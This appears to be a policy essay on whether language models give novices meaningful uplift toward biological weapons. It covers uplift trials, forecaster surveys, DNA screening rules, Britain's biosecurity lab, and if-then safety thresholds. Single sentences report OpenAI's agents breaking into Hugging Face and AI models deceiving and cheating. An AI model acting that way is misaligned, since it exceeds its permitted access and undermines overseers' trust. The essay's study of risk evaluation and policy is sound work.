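By mid-2025, the claim that a chatbot offers no more than a search engine was false as a general statement about what language models can do. In Scale AI and SecureBio's study, novices with models answered more than three times as many questions correctly as novices with only the internet. The claim had been a defensible reading of the evidence on 2023 models, although OpenAI's results for biologists already suggested that a chatbot might offer more.

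Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and getting all the information assembled, and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success. Critics who said that everything was online had often assumed that people could find and assemble it. The Virology Capabilities Test exaggerates the gap because its developers deliberately chose questions that are hard to answer by searching, but the novices also did better with models on most of the other tests.

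The comparison with a search engine was much more accurate for laboratory work. Active Site's internet-only group completed the core tasks about as often as the group with models, which supports LeCun's 2023 objection about laboratory work.

The sceptics who said that laboratory skill would remain a barrier have so far been right about the outcome for novices, but their explanation was less accurate. Many novices learned to grow cells without a mentor, and much of the failure on the DNA task came from bad designs, which better models could correct.

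Their prediction that skill "will remain a barrier" had the same weakness as the one they attacked, because it gave no date and no success rate at which the barrier would count as having fallen. If 15% of novices completed the core tasks with a 2026 model, nearly triple the rate in the 2025 trial, warners could cite the increase and sceptics could still cite the 85% who failed.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

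Before the results were known, the 77 forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted what percentage of novices in each group would complete the three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

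Chance can't explain all the forecasting errors. With 77 people in the model group, a result of 5.2% is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high. The internet-only result is compatible with about 3% to 14%, which includes the superforecasters' forecast and the overall median but is far below the virologists' 30%.

The virologists' main mistake was overestimating novices. They thought that almost one in three would succeed with the internet alone. They expected models to raise that rate by about a third, a smaller proportional effect than the doubling that superforecasters predicted. The specialists were the most optimistic about beginners, which is awkward for the usual argument about tacit knowledge, that specialists know best how hard their work is for outsiders.

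None of the differences between the groups of forecasters was statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasts to allow for chance, the groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples.

In the two surveys, experts expected models to take much longer than they did to match virologists on a written test, and to help novices in a laboratory more than they did. Amodei was roughly right about the test but wrong about laboratory help for novices using mid-2025 models. Both he and the experts seem to have assumed that knowing the answers would help more in the laboratory than it did.

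After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that about 7% of the model group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures imply that even much better models will barely help novices complete the whole sequence for several years. If Anthropic is right about what Mythos 5.1 can do for people with basic training, a trial with that model could well show that their forecasts were too low again.

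### What is known about trust

No study appears to have measured whether the null results reduced trust in the people who gave the warnings. To measure this, researchers would have to ask the same people, before and after a result, how much they trust AI developers and biosecurity researchers on this subject. A poll showing that people distrust AI companies would not be enough, because the distrust could be about jobs or privacy.

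Parry and colleagues' follow-up survey is the closest evidence on whether the warnings lost credibility. Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's result and gave new estimates of the risk that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The best null result available surprised most of these forecasters, but 60% of them were at least as worried as before. Some may have moved towards the group because they also saw one another's forecasts. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

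The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions help explain why their estimates changed so little. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7%. Even a 50% success rate would raise that estimate only to 1.3%. The forecasters regarded novices' laboratory skill as one of several influences on the risk, so a laboratory trial in which models helped little could not lower their estimates by much.

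This measures belief in the danger, which is related to trust in the people who warned about it but different from it. A forecaster could keep the estimate at 0.3% and still decide that Anthropic exaggerates. The participants were also specialists and practised forecasters, who probably react more calmly to a null result than newspaper readers or members of Congress do.

There is some evidence of distrust among critics, but much of it predates the studies. 1a3orn's essay, which suggested that funders had paid for the conclusions they wanted, came out before RAND's null result. Amodei does not mention the null results as a cause of the backlash he describes, although he is not a neutral judge of why people stopped listening.

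Officials' statements suggest that the warnings kept much of their influence. Bartz had reported alarm among both Democratic and Republican senators after the 2023 hearing. In December 2024, almost a year after the RAND and OpenAI studies, the sceptical paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* complained that media reports featuring think tank and company chiefs had led to attention from policymakers. It also described how AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain were developing biological tests for models.

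The annual public threat speeches by MI5's director general, McCallum, offer a more recent comparison. In October 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were using AI for propaganda, weapons research and finding targets, but he also cautioned against exaggeration and alarmism, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report. In October 2026 he called biological weapons the misuse of AI "to which I'd attach greatest weight", but said this was "not yet realised".

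The null result from Active Site's laboratory trial came between the two speeches. McCallum did not say what had increased his concern, and MI5 has information that the public lacks. His 2026 warning was close to Amodei's written forecast, including its condition. He worried that people with little sophistication could become more capable if guardrails failed. LBC's headline included that condition, which the 2023 news reports had left out.

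Although he took the danger seriously, he wanted someone other than the AI companies to check their claims. He announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5 whose reports should "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

### US policy

Policy is the most visible sign that officials took the warnings seriously, but it is hard to interpret because governments often adopt a measure for several reasons. The best example is screening synthetic DNA orders, which specialists had recommended long before chatbots.

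President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued three months after Amodei's testimony, explicitly linked screening to AI. It directed agencies that fund life sciences research to require screening as a condition of funding. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quotes an official explanation that this would manage risks "potentially made worse by AI". The timing and wording suggest that warnings about AI had some influence, but they don't show whose warnings did.

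President Trump rescinded the order after he returned to office in 2025. The order covered AI policy in general, so its repeal is little evidence that the new administration had lost trust in the warnings about biology. Trump then issued a different order, on the safety of biological research, which would have extended screening to researchers without federal funding, according to Transformer. The government missed the deadline for issuing the new rules.

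ChinaTalk writes that biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" in Washington during this period. This is evidence of neglect, but neither ChinaTalk nor Transformer links the neglect to the null results. Biosecurity also remained in the administration's written policy. A January 2026 briefing by the advocacy group ARI (2026) lists the administration's AI Action Plan and a memo on research priorities among the documents that support screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was also advising the government's AI testing centre on designing biosecurity tests under the same plan.

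Interest revived in 2026. Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) reported that senators from both parties introduced a bill in early February, the same month that Active Site published its null result. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The letter, quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, calls this "a rare moment of agreement" among people who often disagree. Another signatory was Alexandr Wang of Meta, a company whose former chief AI scientist had been one of the best-known sceptics.

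The letter is weaker evidence of concern about biological weapons than its list of signers suggests. As ChinaTalk observes, companies that make DNA bear most of the cost of screening, and companies that make AI models bear hardly any. An AI executive who doubts the danger can therefore sign at almost no cost to the company, and one who believes in it can sign in the hope that lawmakers will regulate DNA suppliers first.

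On 5 November 2026 the White House published a DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by two NTI biosecurity specialists, describes much firmer rules than those the government issued in 2024. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

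The policy does not cover private laboratories and takes full effect only in October 2027. Specialists welcomed it with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes their reactions and mentions growing worry about AI as background to the policy. Drew Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the standards agency responsible for much of the work will get enough funding. Kevin Esvelt, who helped write the 2023 classroom paper, considers some of the key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

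Trust in the 2023 warnings is only one possible reason for the policy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, DNA companies' support for binding rules, and biosecurity-related incidents. The companies have a commercial reason to want such rules. According to the policy's preamble, as reported by NTI, responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

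The administration was also tightening its control of biological research for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a July 2026 policy that bans federal funding for some experiments that could make biological agents more dangerous. Its penalties include a five-year loss of eligibility for funding, as do those in the DNA rules. The two policies look like parts of one effort to control federally funded biology, and AI is at most one reason for it.

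ChinaTalk gives another explanation for the renewed interest, one that involves AI but not biology. It credits a ban, later lifted, on Anthropic's Fable model and the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It says these events led people in Washington to suspect that the risks of advanced AI, including biological ones, might not be purely theoretical. If that is right, the biological warnings gained credibility from a computer break-in, which is not evidence about whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus.

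### Britain's biosecurity initiative

Britain's measures mention AI more directly. In October 2026 the government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and other countermeasures (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their own models, which presumably cost them less than the same sum in cash.

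In an announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government warned that increasingly capable AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity". This is a cautious version of the 2023 warning, and the government would have had little reason to include it if it had stopped believing it. The government also accepted the companies as partners, which suggests that their warnings had not made them unwelcome.

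The government had other possible motives for the lab. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes it as part of a strategy to keep Britain relevant in AI although the United States and China build the leading models. Reid also quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI. Anthropic therefore had good access to the government as well as a persuasive argument, and the announcement doesn't show which mattered more.

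The UK government had also been working on biological threats under a 2023 strategy that covers a range of risks, and had already promised money for a network of national biosecurity centres. The new lab will start by working on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. All of this would be useful in a natural pandemic, so ministers could have considered the lab worth funding even if they thought the chatbot warnings were probably wrong.

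## Matching a warning to the capability level of the models

The American DNA screening rules and the British biosecurity lab came more than three years after Amodei's Senate testimony, and models kept improving in the meantime. Whether that was too slow depends on three dates: when early signs of a dangerous ability appear, when models cross the threshold at which it becomes a real danger, and when a response is in force. A warning is in time only if

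date of warning + time needed to respond ≤ date of crossing.

If the person giving the warning waits for a study first, the time the study takes goes on the left side as well.

### The delays in this case

The table counts from July 2023, when Amodei told the Senate that AI systems were showing the "first, nascent signs of risk".

| Date | Event | Months after the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 outscores most virologists on a written test | 21 |
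| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on stronger biological safeguards | 22 |
| January 2026 | California's law on the most powerful models takes effect | 29 |
| February 2026 | Active Site publishes its laboratory trial | 31 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic judges that a model can help people with basic training make a known weapon | 38 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 41 |
| October 2027 | Federal DNA screening rules take full effect | 51 |

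If models crossed the threshold in September 2026, when Anthropic made its judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1, California's law took effect eight months before the crossing, but New York's will take effect about four months after it. For a law that took as long as New York's to be in force in time, the warning would have had to come by April 2023, three months before Amodei gave it. If the crossing had come in July 2025, the earliest date in his forecast, the warning would have had to come by February 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

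The two state laws are also limited responses. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), California's was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most powerful models, and New York's final version closely follows it. Disclosure can help outsiders notice a danger, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from answering a dangerous question.

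These intervals show how long the responses took, but a determined legislature could have moved faster. Much of the time went to disagreement, including the fight over SB 1047. But laws are slow to take effect even after lawmakers agree. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, about a year after the first signing.

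Waiting for a study would have made the delay much longer. The Active Site trial began on 26 June 2025, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. If lawmakers had started work only after those results, a law that moved at California's pace would take effect in July 2028, and one that moved at New York's pace would take effect in July 2029.

A more basic problem with waiting for proof is that a study can't show that a model gives dangerous help until such a model exists. The response will then be late by the length of the study plus the time needed to respond, which is about three years for an eight-month study and a 29-month response like California's. A timely warning has to rest on weaker evidence, such as early signs or a forecast, so some timely warnings will turn out to be wrong.

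How much a delay matters depends partly on whether a developer can reverse its decision. Righetti, writing for METR, argues that if a trial finds a problem with a closed model, the developer can still tighten safeguards, and that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says this doesn't apply to irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

Using his own risk model, Righetti estimates that if AI reached his threshold and nobody added safeguards, expected deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year, or 1,000 for each month of delay. This is an average over a small chance of an enormous disaster, so almost every month would pass without an attack. Closed models also usually have some safeguards already, which would lower the figure. Still, a regulator who accepted his central estimate might not tolerate a few months of delay.

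### Building a warning around a threshold

People can warn early without claiming that the danger has arrived by saying in advance what would show that it has. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes promises of the form "if a model has this ability, these safeguards must be in place". The developer would delay the model if necessary. He thinks such promises could appeal both to people who expect the ability soon and to people who doubt it will ever appear, because the doubters would expect them to require little more than testing.

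His main example is a model that can advise someone on making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer it only if even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from it, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain it.

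Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the practical substitutes are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from being able to give that help, but a model that passes may not be able to give it either. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by making safeguards compulsory once tests show that a model is getting close.

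Unlike a developer making a commitment that binds itself, someone giving a warning has to persuade other people. They are more persuasive if they also name a result that would lead them to withdraw the warning. Doing so would partly answer 1a3orn, who doubted that regulators would ever relax temporary rules.

Righetti's report proposes a specific trigger with two conditions. AI must enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a moderately complex virus in a randomized trial, and experts must rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory in a planning exercise. He chose a level that he could connect to damage, and he estimates that crossing it would add about $100 billion a year in expected harm, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's safety framework.

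With that trigger, Amodei's 2023 forecast that models might fill in "all the missing pieces" could become the following warning.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Ability | A model without safeguards can guide a science graduate with no laboratory training through the whole process |
| Test | A randomized laboratory trial on a harmless stand-in, with an internet-only group, plus a scored planning exercise |
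| Result that starts preparation | A model matches specialists on a difficult written test |
| Result that triggers action | People with the model complete the laboratory sequence at least 10 percentage points more often, and experts rate the plans satisfactory |
| Action | Developers must have working filters and secure storage before release, and nobody releases a comparable model openly |
| Result that withdraws the demand for action | The trial's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 10 points, which clears only the models tested |

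Most of the studies that people argued about in 2023 and 2024 would have changed nothing under this version of the warning. The classroom exercise had no internet-only group, and the RAND, OpenAI and Meta studies had no laboratory work. The plans in the RAND study did not meet the planning condition, but the chatbots had their safeguards on, so critics could not have used the result to demand the warning's withdrawal.

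OpenAI's o3 would have met the written-test condition in April 2025, a month before Anthropic switched on its new filters. Righetti thinks such filters probably take teams of engineers months to build, so Anthropic must have started on weaker evidence. Preparation therefore has to start at a lower trigger than the one in the table, or be based on a forecast.

Active Site's trial comes closest to the test described, although most of its participants were undergraduates. The upper end of its confidence interval was a gain of 6.9 points, so the demand for action on the mid-2025 models would have been withdrawn in February 2026. Anthropic's biology trials that spring used newer models but involved only written work, and every plan and protocol had a critical flaw. These trials would neither have triggered the action nor cleared the models.

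The conclusion drawn from the Active Site trial depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. If the threshold had been a doubling of the success rate, the trial could not have ruled out that the models met it, because the confidence interval in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. If the threshold had been a 10-point gain on any single task, the models would have exceeded it on growing cells, where the difference was 13.5 points.

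Someone who chooses the wording after seeing the results can therefore get almost any verdict. Righetti published his 10-point threshold before the trial's results came out, but anyone who writes a withdrawal rule now knows what the trial found. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, proposes that developers honour the thresholds they would have set several years ago. This would discourage them from moving a threshold whenever a model approaches it, but people could easily disagree about what thresholds the developers would have set.

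### Where thresholds fail

Written tests stopped being informative before anyone knew how much models helped people in a laboratory. Karnofsky (2024) anticipated this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He proposed naming, for each threshold, the hardest relevant test that somebody could run within about a year. If a model did well on that test, he would assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous ability, because no practical way of checking would remain.

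When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it described the same problem as a "zone of ambiguity", in which quick tests could not show whether the biological risk was low or high. It had supported the Active Site trial to get better evidence, but found its results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the study ended.

Karnofsky describes an experiment that could avoid this delay. Researchers would let novices chat with a human expert, standing in for a future AI model, and compare them with novices without that help. If novices still failed with an expert's advice, better chatbots would probably not help them much for some time. If they succeeded, policymakers would learn that a model as good as the expert could help novices before such a model existed. He wrote in 2024 that some groups were already attempting such experiments but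 could not share the details. A human expert is an imperfect stand-in, since a model can answer at any hour and may know more than any one specialist, but the result would not become outdated with each new release.

Another weakness is that developers set the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and introduced public goals that it said were not hard commitments. It explained that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. That is a reasonable concern, but a promise that a company can revise when it becomes difficult to keep gives outsiders limited protection.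 By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in force.

The release of Claude Opus 4 shows how much an if-then commitment leaves to the developer. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes Anthropic's own finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Anthropic released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards. The commitment allows this, but Anthropic itself decided how large the risk was and whether the safeguards were good enough. The February policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, although Anthropic said its models did not yet require this. Karnofsky thinks governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves.

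Weak tests can also trigger a threshold, since inconclusive results are enough for a "cannot rule out" judgement. Karnofsky expects that nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. If so, a warning based only on "cannot rule out" would stay in force forever, whatever the studies found.

This may be acceptable for a filter that a company can afford and adjust, but it is a poor basis for asking every other developer to do the same or for banning open releases. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by a supporter of these policies, lists agreement about the risks among their original goals. Anthropic reports that this agreement mostly did not emerge. Its uncertainty was enough to justify precautions inside the company but gave it "a weak external case" for asking others to act.

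### How null results expire

A null result applies to particular models, used by particular people with the tools available at the time, and becomes less informative as any of these change. The paper on Active Site's trial says that newer models trained for biology make fewer errors, that people are getting better at using chatbots, and that developers may build tools that make the models easier to use in a laboratory. It warns against treating the result as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced models.

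Righetti counts four major model releases during the eight-week trial. Participants received GPT-5 at the 28th of their 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 at the 35th, so they had Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The result therefore mostly reflects models that were already being replaced when the trial ended.

A simple calculation shows how quickly reassurance can fade. Suppose a null result leaves a 5% chance that the tested models have crossed a threshold, and each new generation has a 20% chance of crossing it if the previous one has not. After three generations, the chance that models have crossed it is

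1 − 0.95 × 0.8³ ≈ 51%.

The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate that an old null result is still evidence. Without the study, someone who started at 50% would now be at about 74%.

Positive results stay relevant longer than null results. If a model clearly helps novices do something dangerous, a more capable successor without safeguards will probably help them at least as much. Some findings from a null result also remain useful. Active Site measured how often novices succeed with only the internet, a rate experts had disagreed about. Researchers can use it to interpret later trials.

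Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests for every model. If each trial took eight months from first session to publication, the newest published result would always concern models that were between eight and 14 months old. This would be much better than a single trial, but a developer would still have to make decisions about its latest model without a laboratory result for it. He suggests that a continuous trial, which recruits new participants as new models appear, could shorten the delay if the need became urgent.

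### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defends having waited before asking for strict laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that threatened millions of people, but not exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Detailed legislation, he argues, might therefore have created pointless work while missing the most important risks.

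He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own policy. He writes that if a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, it may spend 95% of its effort on requirements that hardly matter and leave out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its list, but changing a law is much harder. He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

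Amodei concluded that transparency was the right step until better evidence arrived. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results, which lawmakers could later use to write more precise rules. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hochul raised a related concern in her memo on the original RAISE Act, where she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

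This differs from his Senate testimony in 2023, when he urged Congress to "skate to where the puck is going" and called for compulsory safety tests before release. His essay's account of that period leaves this out. The two positions are partly compatible, because he also warned in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy. He said at the hearing that without a way to measure risk, regulation would be "a rubber stamp", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

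By June 2026, he thought the risks were "clearly here". He now wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and wants the government to be able to block a release. But his main evidence comes from cybersecurity, and he writes only that the biological risks "may soon follow". If his rule is to wait until evidence makes a risk definite, biology had not quite met it by his own account. His proposal is easier to defend as an early response, since a compulsory test is much less of a burden than a ban if the model turns out to be harmless.

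Karnofsky gives the main argument against waiting. He wrote in 2024 that if companies had delayed their safety frameworks until they had researched every part thoroughly, they could have waited for years while prevention became harder or even impossible. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, also wants policymakers to respond to early signs of risk. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says "we can't be in total denial" about risks for which empirical evidence is starting to appear. His examples are deception and cheating by AI models, so the remark supports responding to early evidence in general more than it supports any claim about biological weapons.

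The law firm Wiggin summarises the problem in the report as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait and perhaps intervene too late. Critics of the 2023 warnings worried more about acting too soon, which is why *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* complained about the influence of company and think tank chiefs.

There is little sign so far that the warnings led to badly misdirected laws about biology, since DNA screening is worthwhile anyway and the state laws mainly require disclosure. The warnings have most clearly burdened developers, which pay for the filters, and biologists whose harmless questions the filters block. The liability scheme that Gopal and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have been riskier, given the state of testing at the time.

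The two sides agree more on method than on timing. Transformer noted that a call by academics for evidence-based AI policy closely resembled if-then commitments, because it also linked particular abilities or demonstrated harms to possible responses. This approach works well for a filter that a developer has already built and can switch on within days. But a legislature that needs two or three years to act has to start before tests show that models have crossed the threshold, so it still needs an estimate of how likely that is and how soon it could happen.
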